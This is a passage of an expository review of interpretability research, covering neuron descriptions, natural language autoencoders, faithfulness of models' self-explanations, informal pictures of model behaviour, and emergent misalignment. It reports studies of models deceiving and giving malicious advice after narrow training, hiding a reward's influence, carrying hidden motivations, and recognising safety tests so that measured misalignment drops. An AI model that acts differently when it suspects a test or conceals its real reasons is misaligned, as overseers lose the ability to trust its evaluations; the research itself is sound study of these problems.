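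Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's running list. Shone and Dunlap examined which concepts this contribution contains, in a study Shone worked on as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

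They read the contributions with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues also report that these concepts are a small set compared with the much larger volume of automatic processing, so the lens may miss a second contribution that the model could not verbalise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that noise from some token positions corrupts the lens's results, and offer a version that filters out much of it.

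| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1.7% (2023) | Neurons in GPT-2 XL whose simulated activations matched the real ones closely enough |
| About 90% (2026) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that seem to have one main job |
| 95% (2026) | Correct predictions of whether a passage activates a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with random text |
| About 1% or fewer (2026) | Sampled cases in which one neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once |

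The neuron for "John" responds to two unrelated topics. If researchers classify its inputs, it is evidence against the claim that neurons are simple, but if they classify its contributions, it is evidence for that claim.

Critics have focused on the companion paper. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a perfect description, a full account of one predicted token in the largest model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. inneratom-ai also notes that the 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the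 model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router, since an expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. Nobody has yet reported this check for Goodfire's model. None of these results directly tests the 90% estimate, but a labelling study is in preparation.

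testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the problem of the BERT illusion again. The essay asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, and prompts from which a model has to learn a new pattern. It also suggests a baseline for any explanation, which is whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt.

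Even if a model's neurons were free of superposition, other parts of it could still be hard to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that superposition in the neurons would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Methods that translate activations into words usually work on the residual stream.

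### Training a second model to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* describes how to make the training data. Researchers give a model a prompt that establishes a fact, such as that the model should talk about quantum mechanics, and save its activations. They then pair the activations with a question about the conversation and its known answer, and train a second model to answer the question from the activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who coined the term "activation oracle", added training on more general tasks, such as reconstructing the text around an activation.

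This training works only where researchers already know the answer. For other questions, they have to hope that the skill carries over. An oracle can also guess the answer from the wording of the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

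Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders to avoid the need for known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training takes place in two stages:

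1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then writes several readings of each activation. Reinforcement learning makes readings that lead to a good reconstruction more likely, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error.

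The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The FVE is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. A high FVE does not require the text to be true, or even readable. When the team skipped the first stage in early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

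### How a false reading survives the round trip

A text can identify something without describing it correctly. If someone at a party points out "the man with the champagne" but his glass holds sparkling water, the listener still finds the right man. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that a reading contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation represents or does.

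*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection with measurements of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge that saw only the readings could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the assertions in the readings. One source gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the reading gave three other names. The test compares assertions only with the source, so some unsupported assertions may still be accurate about the model, for example if they describe text the model predicts will come next.

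Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that an index combining unsupported assertions with writing defects rose along with the FVE. Both results count against using a high FVE as evidence that individual claims are true.

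Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims in a reading a reconstruction depends on. The test changes one specific claim to a false alternative and measures whether the reconstruction gets worse. For a released NLA, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But the reconstruction held up when the reading was paraphrased and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to rely more on the general topic than on particular facts.

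A worse failure appeared in Dingeto's artificial tasks, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction relied on, as if "blue" stood for red. A reconstructor trained separately could not use most of these codes, though it could use the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the readings or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word choice or word order. It is weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, since a code in which "blue" stands for red would still work after "blue" was translated as "bleu".

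Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation has length one and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average of the four possibilities is zero, so any guess of length one has an expected squared error of 2. If the reading correctly says that the direction is horizontal, only right and left remain, but their average is still zero, so the expected error of such a guess is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities. Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the single reconstruction with a model of all the activations that fit a reading. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

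Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to correct the readings directly by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The readings became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the readings became vague and full of hedges.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a model that takes a direction in the activations and, instead of describing it, writes example texts that should strongly activate it. Anyone can run these texts through the original network to see whether they do, so false examples are easy to catch. But someone still has to work out what the examples have in common, and there the problem of the BERT illusion arises again.

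### Checking a reading about a model's thoughts

Researchers can easily catch a reading that misquotes the prompt, but a reading such as "the model suspects a test" has no source text to check against, so they have to test predictions derived from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because both kinds of claim were more often true where they could check. They also look for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its readings referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

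The team also tested readings by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was writing the couplet about a carrot, the reading at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited reading had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku at a different layer. These tests give some evidence that the reading identified something the model uses, but the results were inconsistent.

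A second edit is harder to explain as a push towards a particular word. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The behaviour was brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

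Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether its readings of a model's suspicion of being tested change when they should. The team compared test transcripts with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The readings generally changed in the expected direction. They showed signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These rates are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how strongly the model suspects anything. They come from 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript, and in one blackmail test the method missed suspicions that the model had written down.

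A reading also has to add information beyond the prompt and the model's visible output. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by having Qwen3-8B judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. It was usually more accurate when given NLA readings of its own activations than when given the text itself, so the readings brought out information that was in the activations but missing from the model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might gain less from such readings.

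The results are less encouraging for identifying what caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong option. They removed the mark and asked again to establish whether it had caused a wrong answer, then had a judge infer the cause from an NLA reading. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method made the judge noticeably better at this. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

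Information in a reading can also come from the verbalizer's own weights. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation, and AI auditors with an NLA uncovered it in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without one. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some information about the motivation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained everything in the reading.

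### A model's own account of its reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of its own addition when it described the school method of carrying the 1. To test self-explanations more generally, researchers need cases where they know what caused an answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) created such cases in *What Would Falsify It?* by asking 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option.

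In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, or about 1,350 to 1,450 questions. The models then had to explain their answers. In three of the four models tested, the explanations included the expert's opinion as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases (38 questions or fewer). The fourth model's explanations included it in 6.4%.

So the explanations usually left out a major cause. A model might write a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone, or it might draw on the expert's opinion without mentioning it. Both processes could produce the same text, so only experiments on the network can distinguish them.

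Eftekharizadeh proposes that any such experiment needs a control that keeps everything else as similar as possible but removes the identity of the supposed cause:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

In these experiments, the cause is the option that the expert names. Each common kind of evidence has its own alternative explanation and needs its own control:

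| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network account for most of the effect | These parts matter for writing any fluent text | Parts of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any activations from another run would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert named another option, and from neutral text of the same length |
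| A direction in the activations predicts which option the expert named | The information is present, but the model doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels |

Researchers also have to choose the layer before seeing any intervention results, analyse the final test questions only once, and measure the actual size of each edit, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes.

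No result in the first three models passed its control. The most impressive result came from a direction that predicted which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95. Editing the activations along this direction had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels and fitted a new direction, it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, even though it could not represent which option the expert had named. Most researchers would probably have accepted the comparison with the random direction as evidence that the model used the information.

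If a control fails, the experiment has not established a connection between the self-explanation and the real cause. A connection may still exist, because the model may use the information in another layer, in a form that a single direction can't capture, or in parts that nobody tested.

The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits for that measure differed in size. Changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model may have been responding to the agreement rather than the option. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to change the option while keeping the agreement the same, and use real and control edits of equal size.

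## Predictions from an informal picture of the model

People who work with language models often predict what a model will do without looking inside it. They rely on an informal picture, which is a general idea of what kind of thing the model is that doesn't refer to any particular part of the network. Three pictures are common:

- **The simulator picture:** a model continues a text as its author might, so it can play any character who could appear in that text.
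- **The predictor picture:** whatever task a user sets, the model is still a system trained to predict Internet text, so it does best when the task and the answer are common.
- **The persona picture:** after a model has learned to play many characters, further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and this is the character users talk to.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the persona picture in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus in 2022. They work at Anthropic and say the picture has helped them predict how models behave.

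### What counts as a prediction

To get a checkable prediction from an informal picture of a model, someone must use it to state an outcome, the conditions under which it should occur, and its probability before seeing the result. Most discussion of chatbots falls well short of this. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, complains that people post a screenshot of one conversation as proof of what a model can or can't do, though they have rarely said in enough detail what would count as evidence.

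Marks and colleagues give an example that someone could turn into a proper prediction. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it either to claim that it doesn't know them or to say that it can't share them. On the persona picture, training it to claim ignorance teaches the network that the Assistant is the kind of character who lies, so the model should become more willing to lie about other things.

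To make this checkable, a researcher would have to name the model, the number of training examples, a set of unrelated questions, and a rule for deciding which answers are lies. The researcher could then predict, with 85% probability, that the first version will lie on at least five more questions out of 200 than the second. Unlike "the model may become less honest", this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

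### From a good record to a correct picture

When someone's predictions keep coming true, it is tempting to conclude that their picture of the model is right. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The predictions follow from the picture, and not from experience with similar models.
2. The forecaster fixed them before seeing the results.
3. The record includes the failures as well as the successes.
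4. The predictions did better than a simple baseline.
5. Rival pictures would have led to worse predictions.
6. Therefore, the picture is probably right about what produces the behaviour.

A flexible picture may not imply any particular result. Suppose researchers train a model to write insecure code. If the model then becomes malicious in general, a supporter of the persona picture can say it has taken on a malicious character. If it only writes worse code, the supporter can say it has taken on the character of a careless programmer. If nothing else changes, the supporter can say the Assistant's character was already too firmly established. Each explanation sounds reasonable afterwards, so none of these results would have counted against the picture.

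An impressive record of predictions can also result from selection. If 100 people each guess the results of five experiments by flipping a coin, about three will get all five right, and those three are the most likely to write about their method.

Rival pictures matter because a result can favour one picture over another only if the two gave it different probabilities:

odds after the result = odds before it × (probability under picture A / probability under picture B)

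If the result had an 80% probability under both pictures, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the result surprised everyone else.

Even if the first five statements are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. They show only that the picture predicts these behaviours better than the rivals someone thought to compare it with. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre.

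### Scoring ten forecasts

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster with a picture of a model gives ten events a probability of 80% each, and eight of them occur. Each success adds 0.04 (0.2²) and each failure adds 0.64 (0.8²), for an average of 0.16. Someone who knows nothing about the model, except that researchers usually test effects they expect to find, might say 70% every time. The table also shows the scores if only seven of the events had occurred.

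| Forecast for every outcome | Score if eight occur | Score if seven occur |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster easily beats a coin flip but barely beats the person who always says 70%, and one different result would have reversed their order. The record is also only about 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 80% as it is if the true rate is 70%. If the true rate is 80%, the forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after around 250 independent outcomes.

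Insight would show up more quickly if the forecaster could tell which outcomes would occur and which wouldn't. Someone who gave 95% to the eight that occurred and 20% to the two that didn't would score 0.01. A useful picture therefore has to identify the cases in which a model will not do what people expect.

### Predictions from the training objective

In one of the best tests of an informal picture, *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the predictor picture and asked what mistakes a system would make if it had been trained to predict the next word of Internet text. They compare this to explaining a bird's memory by its way of life. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

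They made three predictions about tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex.
- They will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- They will also do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People use shifts of 1, 3 and 13 much more often than others. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts but less than 3% of those with any other shift. It got 76% right with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't easily explain this gap, since counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three.

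Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | More common version | Rarer version |
|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

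The last two rows are the most informative. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but mentions of ascending and descending order differ only by a factor of 1.5. The picture therefore implies a large gap in performance between sorting words forwards and backwards, and little or no gap for numbers, which is what McCoy and colleagues found. A general weakness at sorting backwards would not explain the difference between words and numbers.

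Both models did better on the common version of the task in all seven pairs. If each version were equally likely to come out ahead, a given model would produce this result one time in 128. However, chance is a weak alternative to test against, because almost any picture of machine learning implies that a system does better at tasks it has had more training on.

The prediction about answers is more distinctive. McCoy and colleagues derived it from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

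P(input | output) × P(output)

With a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer. But a network will have learned that factor only approximately, so several messages will remain possible, and the second factor will favour the most ordinary one. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones. Its errors also tended towards more ordinary text, as expected. For example, it wrote "Annabeth" when a message contained the invented name "Annathon".

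A system that simply moved each letter back 13 places would do equally well on both kinds of message, so the result is strong evidence against GPT-4 working that way, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 does instead. The network might decode each word separately and then smooth out the sentence, or it might predict the sentence from a few words it identifies.

The third prediction had weaker support. GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences correctly and 11% of unlikely ones, but GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The prediction was also hard to refute, because McCoy and colleagues expected the effect to appear only sometimes.

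GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which did not fit the prediction, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents. That could be true, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

### The same predictions on a reasoning model

OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. It still did better when the correct answer was more likely. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

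o1 scored close to 100% on both the common and rare versions of several tasks, so the effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. The team therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the same letter, o1 was again better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the messages were less likely. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes used more tokens on the rare version. It got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter acronyms right, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

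These follow-up tests could have failed, so they support the picture. The rerun as a whole is weaker evidence. According to the paper, o1 might be less sensitive to probability because OpenAI had trained it to reason, but it might remain sensitive because it was probably also trained to predict text. The paper describes a mixture of the two as consistent with its approach, but almost any mixture would have been. The test would have been stronger if the team had said beforehand how much of each effect would remain.

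### A result that few people expected

Informal pictures were worse at predicting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Evans and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to give users code with undisclosed security flaws. The model also began to deceive people, give malicious advice and praise Nazis.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without telling them that the team already had it. The people surveyed did not expect the result. Evans also knows of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it.

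Many researchers now find the result easy to explain with the persona picture. An assistant that is helpful about everything except Python code would be a very strange character, and the training data would have contained few examples of one. A character who is bad in many ways is more familiar, so training produces that one instead. But the simulator picture behind this explanation had been in print since 2022. The survey shows that the explanation was much easier to find once people knew the result. It doesn't prove that the picture was useless for prediction, because the survey was small and nobody reported how many respondents thought of models as simulators.

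The team's control experiments fit the persona explanation. The misalignment went away when they trained the model on secure code, and mostly went away when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Weaker models showed much less misalignment after training on insecure code. Evans suggests these models may not understand what makes the code harmful, but says nobody fully understands the differences between models.

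Forecasters of such results need to be careful about what they measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. A forecast can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, which would have counted as a success for anyone who had predicted a quick recovery. The researchers later found that the apparent recovery was largely due to differences in response length.

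### What the persona picture predicts

Marks and colleagues predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This rule explains emergent misalignment. It also explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

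The rule also explains why asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevents most of the damage. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying.

Researchers already knew about these results when Marks and colleagues published the rule in February 2026, so the results show that the picture can unify known findings but not that it can predict new ones. Marks and colleagues also make predictions, including that adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text will make assistants behave better. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding more descriptions of good AI behaviour led to better behaviour in the finished assistant, and adding more descriptions of bad behaviour led to worse. This is a success for the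 persona picture, but anyone who thinks that models imitate their training text would have expected it too.

The paper acknowledges findings that seem to count against the picture. Models sometimes say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about whether 3 + 5 = 8 by saying no and then correcting itself. People rarely make such mistakes. Marks and colleagues compare them to a character in a story saying that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. In their view, a mistake counts against the picture only if the text has a purpose other than portraying the character.

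This is a plausible account of the mistakes, but it makes the picture much harder to refute. Human-like behaviour supports the picture, and most other behaviour is explained as a failed attempt to portray someone human-like. The account would yield predictions only if someone said in advance which mistakes come from the network's limited abilities.

One of their own experiments shows how rival pictures can fit the same result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude would solve a dice problem (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained assistant generally favoured the outcome with the task it preferred,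 while the network before assistant training was typically close to 50%.

The result counts against the view that an assistant is still purely a predictor of text. Marks and colleagues explain how three other views could accommodate it:

- The network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's.
- The network has learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant wants.
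- The network has no preferences, but the Assistant's traits leak into other text that it writes.

The experiment can't support one of these views over another, because nobody derived different probabilities from them beforehand. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the persona picture is. It seems to them that the picture did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, but they don't report a scored record of predictions.

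### A rival without characters

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a simple measurement predicts emergent misalignment better than talk of an evil persona. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the harmful training prompts and calculate the average of its activations in a middle layer.
2. Run it on each of 822 test prompts and measure how far the activations are from that average.
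3. Train the model on the harmful data.
4. Have a second model rate how evil the trained model's responses to the test prompts are.

Prompts closer to the training data led to more evil responses. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and how evil the responses were was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before the harmful training, the correlation for the same models was only −0.07. When Li and colleagues instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

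The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and did the reverse with insecure code. Across the models and datasets they tried, misalignment was 52.5% lower on average when the examples were written as code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before the harmful training can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. Two groups have now linked measurements from before training to behaviour after it, which is much closer to a real forecast than an explanation given after the fact.

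The correlation of −0.73 still overstates how well anyone could predict a single response. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also chose the layer with the strongest correlation for each model after seeing the results, though they found the same pattern in many other layers. For three of the four datasets (all but the insecure code), prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for an evil answer.

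Li and colleagues conclude that their results refute the persona explanation. The results are good evidence against the simple version, in which harmful training has the same effect as an instruction to be evil. A supporter could reply that the network infers a character who is evil mainly in situations like those in the training data, or that a mistake in code looks more like a bug than like malice. Both replies are reasonable, but neither was part of the explanation before Li and colleagues did the experiment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers still don't know why such narrow training has such broad effects, and they have not yet tested the competing explanations against each other.

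### Prediction without a mechanism

The distance measurement predicts which prompts will bring out bad behaviour, but doesn't explain how the network produces it. Scaling laws are a purer example. They are formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. One form is:

loss = a × Cᵇ + c

C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the lowest loss that more computation could reach, and b is a small negative number. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computation would reduce the part of the loss above c by about 37%.

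OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using a formula fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI had specified the outcome and the conditions in advance, and the prediction was a single number that could easily have been wrong.

By these standards, the scaling law has a better record than any of the informal pictures, but it contains no information about how GPT-4 performs any task. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to establish a claim about mechanism.

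An average loss is also a poor predictor of particular behaviours. The same report describes a task on which earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

Some forecasts concern particular behaviours. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each of a small set of prompts was to produce a harmful response, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, which let them forecast the worst cases among up to about 1,000 times as many prompts. Unlike estimates deduced from a model's weights, these forecasts assume that the new prompts resemble the ones already tested. They could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they do not explain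 why it would help with the chemicals.

### Whether claims about internals need behaviour

Good predictions may not reveal a mechanism, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that it would be a mistake to ignore behaviour and look only inside the network, especially for claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions.

People can accept a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. A probe that tells true statements from false ones could succeed whether a model believes the true ones or only accepts them, so its success would not be enough to show that the model believes them. Philosophers distinguish the two on the grounds that belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends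 on what is at stake. Researchers would need to vary the evidence and the stakes over many conversations and observe what the model does to find out which it has.

Friedman and Duede take another argument from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that affect a small area of the body. When they tested these localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who don't know how people use a model may choose prompts that never activate the mechanism they are looking for.

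These are good reasons to think behavioural evidence is indispensable. An explanation of how a model does something has to start with an accurate description of what it does, and words like "belief" imply a pattern of behaviour that no single measurement can establish.

The reply is that behaviour alone can't distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs, as with the two networks that add by different methods. Marks and colleagues describe a case where this would matter for safety. In their example, a network can play two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character is lying.

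More questions might distinguish between the two. If someone asked about the Olympics and an election from 2023 in the same message, Bob would know about neither. But a network that switched characters from one sentence to the next would pass this test too. Researchers could then look for internal signs of deception, such as a feature that is active when characters in ordinary stories lie. They would still need behavioural tests to confirm that the feature tracks lying and not just discussion of sport.

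Trott regards the two kinds of research as complementary, with researchers using behavioural tests to establish what a model can do and internal experiments to try to find out how it does it. For the Olympics model, the mechanism affects what a developer should expect next. A network that has learned to play a lying Alice may start to lie about other subjects, while one that switches to Bob has learned only when to change characters.

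## Practical success as evidence of understanding

Many interpretability researchers now judge a method by whether it does something useful that simpler methods can't, such as uncovering a hidden goal or stopping a bad habit. Some also treat this kind of success as evidence about how the network works. Their argument has the following form:

1. The method rests on a claim about what happens inside the model.
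2. It works better than methods that make no such claim.
3. It would be unlikely to work so well if the claim were false.
4. Therefore, the claim is probably true.

A method can work even if nobody knows why. Doctors gave people aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, so its success was not evidence for any particular mechanism. Success is also weak evidence if researchers compared their method only with poor ones, or if they tried many versions and reported only the best.

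### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its safety tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, such as a series of emails that tempted it to commit blackmail. The measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Nanda and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, attribute the drop to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was much better at this than earlier models.

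Anthropic's researchers found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. These features were active on the blackmail emails, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) reports. The researchers then used steering to suppress such features. They also used a simpler method, which Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes in outline:

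1. Run the model on a prompt that says it is in a test, and on another that says it is talking to a real user.
2. Subtract the activations on the second prompt from those on the first to get a steering vector.
3. Subtract a multiple of this vector from the model's activations as it works through a scenario.
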